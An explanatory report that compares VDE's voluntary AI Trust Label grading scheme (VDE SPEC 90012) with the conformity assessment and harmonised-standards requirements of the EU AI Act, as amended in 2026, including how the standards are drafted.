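# VDE's AI Trust Label and the EU AI Act: conformity assessment and harmonised standards

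## What must a provider show before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU?

VDE is the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies. It tests and certifies products, advises companies and runs DKE, the German electrotechnical standards organisation, which represents Germany in the European standards body CENELEC and its worldwide counterpart IEC. In April 2022 VDE published VDE SPEC 90012, a specification for grading AI products from A to G. The proposed AI Trust Label would display those grades on products. The label is voluntary. VDE presents it as a way to prepare for the EU AI Act, which companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to comply with.

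The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it and took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment changed the dates, the procedure for products already covered by other EU safety laws, and the way authorities approve independent assessors, but it left the substance of the high-risk requirements largely unchanged.

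Most of the duties fall on the provider. Under the amended Act, the provider is the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company that only uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties.

### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

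A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to.

Annex III lists the high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgement and still register the system. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption.

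The products are those covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk under this heading if one of these laws requires a third party to assess a product, and the system is either that product or a safety component of it. The 2026 amendment narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

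The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and radio equipment. But almost none of the Act applies directly to Section B products, such as cars, aircraft and trains, and the requirements are to be written into each sector's own rules instead. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

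The requirements for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The EU justified the delay by citing the late arrival of technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if this exemption covers them.

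### The requirements

Articles 9 to 15 concern the system itself, and Article 17 concerns the company behind it.

- Article 9: the provider must run a risk management process over the system's whole life, test against metrics and thresholds that it has fixed in advance, and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an acceptable level.
- Article 10: the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors and as complete as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias.
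- Article 11: technical documentation must exist before the system goes on sale, with the contents listed in Annex IV.
- Article 12: the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 13: the deployer must receive instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks.
- Article 14: people must be able to oversee the system while it is in use, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
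- Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must reach an "appropriate" level, and the instructions must declare the accuracy.
- Article 17: the provider must have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and internal accountability.

None of these articles sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum error rate. The appropriate levels depend on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the provider must justify its own figures. A system either conforms or does not, and the Act has no equivalent of VDE's seven grades.

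### What harmonised standards add

Technical standards are supposed to fill in this open wording. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, Article 40 requires authorities to presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" applies only to those requirements, so a standard on logging, for example, would not help a provider show that its training data complies.

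For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) grants a presumption of conformity only with the requirements in Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15), which leaves out Article 17 on quality management, in Section 3. The 2026 amendment nevertheless instructs the Commission to request standards that support a presumption of conformity with both sections and with the product laws in Annex I.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. Under Annex IV, a provider that does not apply them must describe in detail the solutions it chose instead and list any other standards and technical specifications it applied. That list could include a document like VDE SPEC 90012, though applying it would not create a presumption of conformity. A provider that does not use harmonised standards must make a fuller case that its system complies, and for some products it also loses the choice of conformity assessment procedure.

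If harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission issue its own technical rules, called common specifications. It may do so only if the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline, or produced standards that do not comply with the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal, and none likely to appear there within a reasonable time. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. They are somewhat harder to depart from, because a provider that does so must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. When a harmonised standard on the same requirements is published in the Official Journal, the Commission must repeal the overlapping specification.

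### Three routes through conformity assessment

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows, before sale, that its system meets the requirements. Article 43 provides three routes.

The lightest form of conformity assessment is internal control under Annex VI, which the provider carries out without an outside assessor. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, uses the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, and verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale match that documentation. Internal control is the prescribed route for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, all except biometrics. It covers systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. The Commission may later move some of these systems to outside assessment, but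 it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether enough assessors are available.

The second route, under Annex VII, requires assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. It applies to biometric systems for remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, where the law permits them. A provider of such a system that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between internal control and a notified body. A provider that has applied a standard only in part, or not at all, must use a notified body, as must every provider while neither standards nor common specifications exist. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, a notified body must assess the restricted part. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, the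 market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

For products under Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the existing product law, which then also covers the AI requirements. The assessor also examines the quality management system and has the same rights of access to data and models as under Annex VII. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. The European Union confirmed in 2026 that a manufacturer that adds a high-risk AI component keeps this option, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI requirements. A system covered by both Section A and Annex III follows the product law's procedure.

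After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking sole responsibility for the statement that the system complies, and keeps it available to authorities for ten years. The provider then affixes the CE marking, which shows that a product meets the EU rules that apply to it. Software sold digitally carries a digital marking, and if a notified body was involved, its identification number follows the mark. For most Annex III systems, the provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database before sale. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead, and entries on law enforcement and migration go into a non-public section of the database.

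A substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, requires a new conformity assessment. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider described in advance in its documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

### What a notified body examines, and who appoints it

Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice and submits the documentation of its quality management system and the AI system. The body may have full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant. It can demand more evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can access the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed. If the training data fall short, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.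 If the system passes, the body issues a certificate, valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for Annex I systems. The body then audits the provider periodically, sometimes with new tests of the system.

An organisation that wants to do this work applies to the notifying authority in its own country. Article 31 requires it to be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and to have permanent access to staff who know the relevant kinds of AI and data. It may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement, a rule that is relevant to organisations such as VDE that both test and advise. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant holds an accreditation certificate and two months otherwise.

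Each body is designated to assess only particular kinds of AI system. The 2026 amendment added a list of codes to identify these kinds by product law, biometric use or technology. A body that wants to assess AI in medical imaging would need both the code for medical devices and the code for machine learning on images and video.

Germany was late in setting up these arrangements. The EU rules on notification have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Notification*, a web page of the German Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur). The page also describes notified bodies as necessary for high-risk systems in general, which is too broad because some systems can use the internal control route instead. The German implementing law, KI-MIG, entered into force only on 29 July 2026. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that day that it had become the main market surveillance authority, which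 checks systems already on sale.

Authorities other than the agency appoint some of the assessors. Under the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the authorities that already notify assessors under each product law also do so for AI in those products. For biometric systems, this is the job of the market surveillance authority that Germany must name under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Until Germany names that authority, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) does the job, while the national accreditation body DAkkS evaluates and monitors the applicants.

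Germany therefore had the legal basis in place by late 2026, but designation was far behind across the EU. The European Commission had already named delays in designating authorities and assessors as a problem when it proposed the amendment in November 2025. After the political deal on the amendment, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation procedures might begin in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices, which the association called challenging in light of earlier product regulations. It made this forecast before the final texts were adopted, and Germany's law came sooner than the association had assumed. Germany could therefore start early, but the first certificates under the Act still seem unlikely before 2027.

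For products, bodies already notified under a Section A law may also assess the AI requirements, provided that their existing notification checked their independence and competence on the points the AI Act specifies. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the product requirements apply. The article itself sets only the deadline for seeking designation. It may therefore be unclear whether a body still awaiting designation in spring 2028 can carry out these assessments.

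### A recruitment tool and a medical device

Software that ranks job applications is high-risk because Annex III lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates under employment. The exemption for minor tasks is unlikely to apply, because ranking people on their personal data will normally count as profiling.

The company follows the internal control procedure. It has to check, among other things, whether its training data represent the people who will apply, and whether a recruiter can understand and overrule a ranking. It records the results in the technical documentation, signs the declaration, adds a digital CE marking and registers the tool, uploading the declaration and the instructions for use and leaving the fields for a notified body's certificate empty. Harmonised standards would make compliance easier to demonstrate but would not change the procedure. From 2 December 2027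 the company can sell the tool without any outside review. In Germany the first official check, if there is one, would normally come from the Bundesnetzagentur once the tool is on the market.

Software that marks suspected tumours on hospital scans, for example, is a medical device under Regulation (EU) 2017/745, a Section A law. It is high-risk under the AI Act if that regulation requires a third-party assessment, as it does for most devices above the lowest risk class. A notified body for medical devices assesses the medical and AI requirements in one procedure. The manufacturer can add the AI Act's quality management rules to its existing system for medical devices, and it draws up one set of technical documentation and one declaration of conformity for both laws.

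The notified body may inspect the scans used for training, and if they leave out an important group of patients, it can refuse approval until the manufacturer has retrained the software. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equivalent protection, so that the matching AI Act requirement can be limited. The remaining requirements apply to new devices from 2 August 2028, but a model already lawfully on the market by then can stay there without changes.

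## What does a VDE rating measure, and which AI Act requirements does it cover?

A VDE rating consists of five grades, for transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability, each running from A (best) to G. According to VDE (2022), the rating is modelled on the energy label for household appliances. Unlike that label, which reports a measured quantity, a VDE grade depends mostly on what a company has documented and how it organised development. The only percentages in the grading tables concern renewable energy in data centres.

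VDE SPEC 90012, formally titled *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), sets out the grading rules. Christoph Peylo of Bosch and Dirk Slama of the Digital Trust Forum initiated the project, and Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE led it. Hauschke and Hildebrandt also worked for VDE. Of the 17 other experts, nine came from BASF, Siemens and SAP, and the rest from universities, the testing company TÜV Süd, the Steinbeis Institut and the think tank iRights.Lab.

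A VDE SPEC is a consortium document, not a harmonised standard, and the consortium need not involve every interested group. The list of participants includes no public authority or consumer association, and the consortium published no draft before the final version.

The consortium wanted the specification to be "compatible with the emerging AI Act". It hoped that one product description could both demonstrate compliance and set the product apart from its competitors. In April 2022 the Act was still a bill, and the specification takes its definition of an AI system from the Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021. That definition covers software developed with techniques listed in the proposal's Annex I, such as machine learning, logic-based methods and statistics. The final definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, has no such list and covers machine-based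 systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. Annex I of the Act now lists product laws. VDE still offers version 1.0 of the specification on its website.

### How the grades are calculated

VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. The AI Ethics Impact Group, a project led by VDE, presented this model in a 2020 report. Transparency, for example, is a value. One of its criteria is the documentation of data sets (T1), and one indicator for T1 is whether the company has documented the data's origin (T1.1). Observables describe the possible findings for an indicator, each with a grade. For T1.1, an A requires structured datasheets that record who collected the data and how they collected and handled it, while a G means there is no documentation.

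The specification has 15 criteria and 53 indicators. Hauschke and Hildebrandt stress that the lower levels do not follow logically from the values, so people have to make normative choices at every level. One such choice was to count environmental performance towards fairness.

To calculate a grade, the assessor chooses an observable for each indicator and converts its letter into a score, from 0 for A to 6 for G. The assessor then averages the indicator scores for each criterion and rounds the result to a whole number. Averaging and rounding the criterion scores in the same way gives the score for the value, which the assessor converts back into a letter. An exact half rounds up to the worse grade, so an A and a B average to a B. The wording "rounded to the next integer" leaves some doubt about whether smaller fractions also round up.

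Three kinds of indicator can depart from simple averaging:

- A negative anchor is a necessary condition. If it scores G, the whole criterion is G.
- A positive anchor is a sufficient condition. If it scores A, the whole criterion is A.
- A skippable indicator drops out of the average if it does not apply to the product.

The grading tables mark only one anchor, P2.1 on the anonymity of the data, and it is positive. If the company can justify that a data set contains no personal data, criterion P2 is graded A regardless of the grades for the other two indicators, which cover data extraction and privacy attacks. Hallensleben (2023) used the origin of data as an example of a negative anchor in the lecture slides *Operationalising Trust* and called it a minimum requirement. But the slides use a different set of transparency indicators, and T1.1 in the published specification is an ordinary score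 indicator.

If a product contains several models or data sets, the worst one determines the grade for each indicator. All criteria under a value count equally, regardless of how many indicators they contain. Reliability, for example, has eight indicators on design (R1) and two on operation (R2), so each operation indicator counts four times as much as a design indicator.

### A grade of C without any data documentation

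Suppose that the company selling the recruitment tool has no record of where its training data came from and has never analysed their characteristics. T1.1 and T1.2 are both G, so criterion T1 is G. The company does everything else under transparency perfectly: it documents the system (T2), makes the results intelligible (T3) and gives outsiders access (T4), earning an A for each. The transparency score is then:

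(6 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2, or C.

Transparency would still be rated C even if a strict assessor gave a G to the T4 indicator on access to the missing data documentation. One G among T4's four indicators would lower T4 only to C, giving a transparency score of 8/4 = 2, which is a C. Making T1.1 a negative anchor would not lower the transparency rating either, because T1 is already G and anchors have no effect above the level of criteria.

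The same tool would fail the AI Act's requirements, because the provider has to meet every requirement that applies, and good explanations for recruiters cannot make up for missing data records. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 10*, a provider's data management must cover how it collected the data, where they came from, whether they are suitable, and what gaps and biases they contain. The European Commission's *Annex IV* also requires, where relevant, datasheets on the training data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, and on how the data were selected, labelled and cleaned. Smaller companies may present this information on a simplified form but may not leave it out.

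An A for T1 would not prove compliance with Article 10 either. The Act requires data to be sufficiently representative, and a company can fully document a data set that is not. R1.2, on data quality, and F1.6, on bias, come closer to this requirement. For an A on R1.2, the company must examine the completeness and correctness of the data, the labelling process and how well the data fit the conditions in which the system will operate. But the observable does not specify what result is good enough. R1.2 counts towards reliability and F1.6 towards fairness, so a buyer looking only at the transparency grade would not see either result.

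Averaging has a similar effect on the fairness rating, which combines fair development (F1), labour conditions (F2) and ecology (F3). A company that had done nothing about bias, and scored G on F1, could still get a C for fairness if it scored A on F2 and F3. A company with exemplary work on bias but Gs for labour and ecology would get an E, even though its product would be better for a job applicant worried about discrimination.

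### Comparison with the Act's requirements

The specification covers many of the same subjects as Articles 9 to 15 and, to a lesser extent, Article 17. The overlap is closest for documentation and traceability.

| AI Act | Closest VDE indicators | What matches | What is missing or weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9: risk management | R1.3 (testing), R1.5 (risks), R2.1 (monitoring) | Identifying risks, testing, monitoring in use | No duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level; no pass mark set before testing |
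| Article 10: data | T1 (data documentation), A1.1 (data logs), R1.2 (quality), F1.6 (bias) | Origin, preparation, quality and bias | No requirement that the data be sufficiently representative |
| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | T2 (system documentation), A1.2 and A1.3 (development records), R1.8 (technical documentation) | Architecture, inputs, outputs, training method, versions | No complete list of contents; nothing on signed test reports |
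| Article 12: logging | A1.4 (monitoring of learning systems), R2.2 (failures) | Records of behaviour, misuse and failures | A1.4 applies only to systems that learn in use; R2.2 requires logs only for A and B |
| Article 13: instructions | T2, T3 (intelligibility), R1.1 (intended use) | Purpose, characteristics, help in interpreting results | No duty to state accuracy, or performance for particular groups |
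| Article 14: human oversight | A3 (human oversight) | Necessary expertise, handover to a person | All indicators skippable; no general check that people can override or stop the system |
| Article 15: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | R1.4 (changing conditions), R1.6 (security), R2 (operation), P2.3 (privacy attacks) | Robustness, backup measures, security | No grade for accuracy itself; nothing on feedback loops |
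| Article 17: quality management | A1 (life-cycle processes), A2 (feedback channels), R2.1 | Traceability, responsibilities, monitoring | No company-wide quality system or compliance strategy |

The gap in risk management matters most because it affects whether a product is safe enough to sell. For an A on R1.5, the company must document all risks and make the information available to customers. A dangerous product could meet that description if the company disclosed all its dangers. The European Commission's *Article 9* also requires the provider to reduce the risks to an acceptable level, through design where technically feasible.

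Testing has little effect on the reliability grade. R1.3 covers the choice of model, the performance metrics and the testing strategy, and a G means that the company has justified none of them. A counts as 0 and G as 6, so if the other seven indicators under R1 are A, the mean is 6/8 = 0.75 and R1 gets a B. If R2 gets an A, reliability also gets a B. Article 9, by contrast, requires testing before sale.

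VDE's expert article *EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act's logging duty applies to all high-risk systems. A1.4 covers only those that continue to learn, which many do not. A product rating can provide evidence for parts of the quality management system that Article 17 requires, but it cannot show that the company has such a system.

The specification goes further than these articles in other areas. It grades the working conditions of people who label data, including their exposure to disturbing material, and whether the company monitors its suppliers for child labour and human rights violations. Its ecological indicators cover renewable energy, a report on the energy used in training, and the disposal of electronic waste. For the best transparency grades, the company must develop explanations with the people affected and give access to researchers and watchdogs. Article 13, by contrast,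 mainly concerns the deployer, which for the recruitment tool is the employer, not the applicant.

Privacy overlaps more with data protection law than with the AI Act. Criterion P1 is a single yes-or-no question about whether the organisation complies with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A "no" gives a G for P1, but a product with As for the other two criteria would still get a C for privacy.

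*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, a paper by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues published by the research centre Dagstuhl, compares how the AI Act, VDE SPEC 90012 and five other documents treat transparency. The researchers checked each document against 24 criteria, answering yes, no or unclear. At least two authors analysed each document, and at least five settled any disagreement. No two documents had a fully compatible idea of transparency. The researchers judged the definition in VDE SPEC 90012 to be unclear or missing, although the specification has many detailed requirements. Only the specification and the Act specifically addressed transparency towards regulators and public authorities.

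Nearly all the documents treated a system's intended purpose as part of transparency. The exception was VDE SPEC 90012, which grades the description of intended uses under reliability, in R1.1. A provider that used only the transparency indicators to prepare its Article 13 instructions could therefore miss the intended purpose, the first characteristic on the Act's list.

Genovesi and colleagues also found that only the Act explicitly dealt with cases where one company builds on another's general-purpose model. VDE SPEC 90012 lets component suppliers prove individual indicators, which the company assembling the product can then adopt without a further check, but it does not oblige suppliers to provide the information. The study was a pilot that required some interpretation, and it examined only one of VDE's five values. The authors came together through work on Germany's AI standardisation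 roadmap, which DKE helped to organise, so they were not complete outsiders.

### Human oversight

Which of the five indicators on human oversight apply depends on the role that people play in the system:

- With a "human in command", a person makes the final decision on the basis of the system's suggestions. A3.1, on the user's expertise, and A3.2, on the effort needed to understand the system, apply.
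- With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in every decision cycle. A3.3, on human control over decisions, and A3.4, on taking over from the system, apply.
- With a "human on the loop", people can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. Only A3.5, on explaining and changing the way the system decides, applies.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt explain that a system may have only one of these arrangements, in which case the assessor can skip the indicators for the others. This makes sense, because a smooth emergency takeover is important for a vehicle but hardly for software that ranks applications. However, the remaining indicators cover only part of what the Act requires.

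The recruitment tool has a human in command, since the recruiter decides whom to invite. To get an A for A3.1, the company must document what expertise a user needs to judge the results, and that level of expertise must suit the tool's purpose. This matches part of Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limitations and stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much. A tool that requires extended training gets a D or worse for A3.2, although training can be a legitimate way to reduce risk under the Act. The specification's definition of "human in command" includes the ability to override a decision, but neither indicator tests whether the recruiter can do so.

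The gap is wider for systems with a human on the loop. An A for A3.5 requires well-documented decision parameters, tools for explaining decisions afterwards, and a system that the customer can retrain. A product could meet these conditions without allowing anyone to reverse an individual result or stop the system while it is running. Article 14 requires the provider to make both possible, as appropriate and proportionate. The specification mentions a kill switch only as an example of a backup measure under R2.2, which counts towards reliability.

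A company might also argue that its product is fully automated and fits none of the three descriptions. The assessor could then skip all five indicators, and the specification has no rule for a criterion with no indicators to average. If A3 were left out, the accountability grade would depend only on A1 and A2, and the absence of human oversight would not lower it. The text doesn't rule this out, but it is probably unintended, since the specification is written on the assumption that each system has some arrangement for human control, and "human on the loop" is broad enough to fit most products.

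Article 14 allows no such exemption. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. VDE SPEC 90012 has no equivalent rule.

### Could minimum grades close the gap?

The specification sets no minimum grade and uses the same scale at every level of risk. A music recommender and a tumour detector with the same documentation could get the same grades, although a mistake by the detector could be fatal. The Act sets binding requirements based on a system's use and its risks, so a grade alone cannot establish compliance.

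Under the specification, companies, users and public authorities can set their own minimum grades. Hallensleben called the acceptable level in a given application "a political decision", which each jurisdiction makes differently. This approach is reasonable for a measuring scale. A hospital could demand an A for privacy and accept a C for transparency, while another buyer might do the opposite.

Minimum grades for the five values would still be a poor test of compliance. The recruitment tool without any data documentation would meet a minimum of C for transparency. Raising the minimum to A would exclude it. But if fractions below one half round down, a product could get an A for transparency with only a C for T1.1, which means patchy information on the data's origin and no structured datasheets.

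Minimum grades for individual indicators would work better. A buyer that insisted on at least a B for T1.1, T1.2, R1.2 and F1.6 would get much of the information on training data that Annex IV requires. It would still have to check whether the data represent the people it plans to use the system on.

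## Who writes the standards for the AI Act, and what part do VDE and DKE play?

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the harmonised standards for the AI Act. DKE takes part through a German committee that it runs with DIN, the German Institute for Standardization. VDE itself does not write these standards, but one of its employees, Sebastian Hallensleben, has chaired JTC 21. VDE said in 2022 that its work on the AI Trust Label was contributing to European standardisation, but there is little public evidence of this.

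### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The process starts with a standardisation request from the European Commission. The Commission adopted its first request on AI, M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. In 2025 it adopted a new version, M/613, to match the final Act. M/613 legally repealed the 2023 decision, although CEN and CENELEC call it an amendment. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten subjects on which it asked for standards: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

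JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, then drafts the standards in its working groups. Experts join through their national standards bodies. European Commission officials attend the meetings without a vote. They explain the law and warn the experts when a draft departs from it, but they do not write the text. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered for this role.

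A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone may comment. A vote and publication normally follow, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. The Commission's own staff then review the published standard, although the Commission hires outside consultants to do this for some other EU laws. The staff's checklist requires, among other things, that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests be reproducible.

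If the standard passes, the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, with an annex that links the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements. The standard can give a presumption of conformity only after this publication. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

### How Germany takes part

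DIN represents Germany in CEN and its worldwide counterpart, ISO, while DKE represents Germany in CENELEC and IEC. The European and international committees on AI are joint bodies, so DIN and DKE also work through a joint committee, NA 043-01-42 GA. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *AI standardisation*, this committee coordinates the German work and links it with the European and international committees. DIN staff coordinate the joint committee, which belongs to DIN's standards committee for information technology.

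The joint committee agrees on a German position, and delegates present it at JTC 21's plenary meetings two or three times a year. German experts also contribute to the European working groups, some of which meet monthly. Peter Deussen of Microsoft Deutschland, who then chaired the committee, explained this procedure in a DIN and DKE webinar in July 2024 (DIN, *Europäische KI-Normung*, 2024).

The committee has its own working groups (AK), but their structure follows the ISO/IEC committee on AI and not JTC 21. The committee therefore decides case by case which group handles a European project. Deussen gave this incomplete list:

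| Subject | JTC 21 group | German group | State of the project in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | WG 2 | AK 2, foundational standards and conformity | Early discussion; borrowing from ISO/IEC 42001 and a medical device standard |
| Risk management | WG 2 | AK 2 | First version due by the end of 2024; likely to follow the medical device standard ISO 14971 |
| Conformity assessment | WG 2 | AK 2 | Early discussion; content unclear |
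| Trustworthiness framework | WG 4 | AK 4, trustworthiness | Very long document spanning all the Act's requirements |
| Data quality and bias | WG 3 | AK 3, data | Early discussion |
| Accuracy of language processing | WG 3 | Joint group on language processing | Joint project with the ISO/IEC committee |
| Accuracy of computer vision | WG 3 | AK 5, applications | Early discussion |
| Cybersecurity | WG 5 | AK 5 | Early discussion; probably borrowing from ISO/IEC 27090 |

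DKE's formal influence is limited because it and DIN help to form a single national position, and other countries can outvote Germany. Individual Germans can have more say. Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug led the working group on cybersecurity in 2024, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page on the quality management standard lists a German expert, Christian Grafenauer, as convenor. But German experts do not necessarily represent VDE or DKE. Seyerlein-Klug complained that too few experts, especially German ones, were writing text.

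In July 2024 Hallensleben held the most prominent German post, chair of JTC 21. He was also head of AI and digital trust at VDE, where he had led the project behind VDE SPEC 90012. At the webinar he encouraged companies to work on the official standards, and suggested that those that saw a competitive advantage in exceeding the Act's requirements might join the AI Trust Alliance, a membership initiative. He had a professional interest in both the official standards and VDE's scheme, though this does not show that he steered the drafts towards the scheme. It is unclear who chairs JTC 21 in late 2026.

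### Why JTC 21 did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001

JTC 21 prefers to adopt international standards where they fit, which saves work and helps companies that sell worldwide. However, the Commission decided early on that ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on managing AI within an organisation, could not be used to meet Article 17, the Act's requirement for a quality management system. Consultants and certification companies were already offering services based on the standard.

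The main problem is the meaning of "risk". Hallensleben explained that ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as uncertainty, while the Act needs a concept that combines the severity of a harm with its probability. For the company that sells the recruitment tool, losing a large customer could be a risk under ISO/IEC 42001, but the relevant risk under the Act is that the tool treats applicants unfairly, even if no customer notices.

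ISO/IEC 42001 also describes good practice for organisations, whereas the Act regulates products and needs requirements that authorities can measure and enforce. The British standards body BSI (2026) compared the standard with Article 17 in detail and found no counterpart to the duties to report serious incidents, communicate with authorities and notified bodies, and have a strategy for complying with the Act. The standard covers data management, but a company can choose which of those controls to apply.

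JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, EN 18286, using ISO/IEC 42001 as a reference. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can keep its management system, but it has to add what the Act requires.

### The first cited standard

EN 18286 specifies a quality management system for providers of AI systems in any sector (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The German version of the draft was open for comment until 20 April 2026 (DIN, 2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. Its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). The Commission announced the citation on 19 October (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*).

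JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 to support Article 17. The standard includes procedures for risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, but the Commission requested separate standards for the Act's technical requirements on these subjects. A company can therefore follow EN 18286 in full and still have no harmonised standard for judging whether its training data are good enough. EN 18286 also doesn't give providers of biometric systems the option of internal control, because that option depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15.

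The legal effect of the citation is not entirely clear, because Article 40(1) leaves out Article 17. The European Commission likewise referred only to Articles 9 to 15 in a recital to its 2025 request. But the Commission evidently believes that a standard can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17 too, because it assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose. The instruction on new standards in the 2026 amendment supports this view.

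### Delays and the remaining standards

M/593 gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to adopt the standards, according to European Commission slides. By July 2024, Hallensleben expected drafts around the end of that year and publication by about the end of 2025. Companies would then have had roughly half a year to apply the standards before the high-risk requirements took effect, then due in August 2026.

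In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' structure, scope and level of technical detail, and with how they fitted together.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC responded to the delay with exceptional measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a standard had a positive outcome, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026.

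EN 18286 was the first standard for the Act to be published, and at the end of July 2026 the others in the table were still unpublished. Each of them also needs a Commission review before it has legal effect. EN 18286 was cited in the Official Journal about three months after its adoption. At that pace, a standard adopted at the end of December 2026 would be cited in early April 2027, eight months before the requirements for Annex III systems apply. Because the Act was postponed, companies would have slightly more time than under the 2024 plan. But this depends on CEN and CENELEC meeting their new target and on the Commission accepting longer, more technical standards as quickly as it accepted EN 18286.

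The Commission could write common specifications if the standards turn out to be inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Hallensleben proposed, among other things, speeding up agreement by reminding experts how unpleasant common specifications would be for everyone.

### Industry influence, secrecy and excess detail

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained about the Commission to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated AI standardisation and that the public could not see who the experts worked for. The group wanted rules on transparency and balance like those for the Commission's own expert groups, because harmonised standards can affect fundamental rights and form part of EU law once the Commission has cited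 them.

On industry influence, the Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21 launched in March 2025. It found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is fairly weak evidence, because "independents" may include consultants with industry clients, and a headcount does not show who has the time to write drafts. The Commission has no official statistics of its own. It also argued that industry should play a central role, because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

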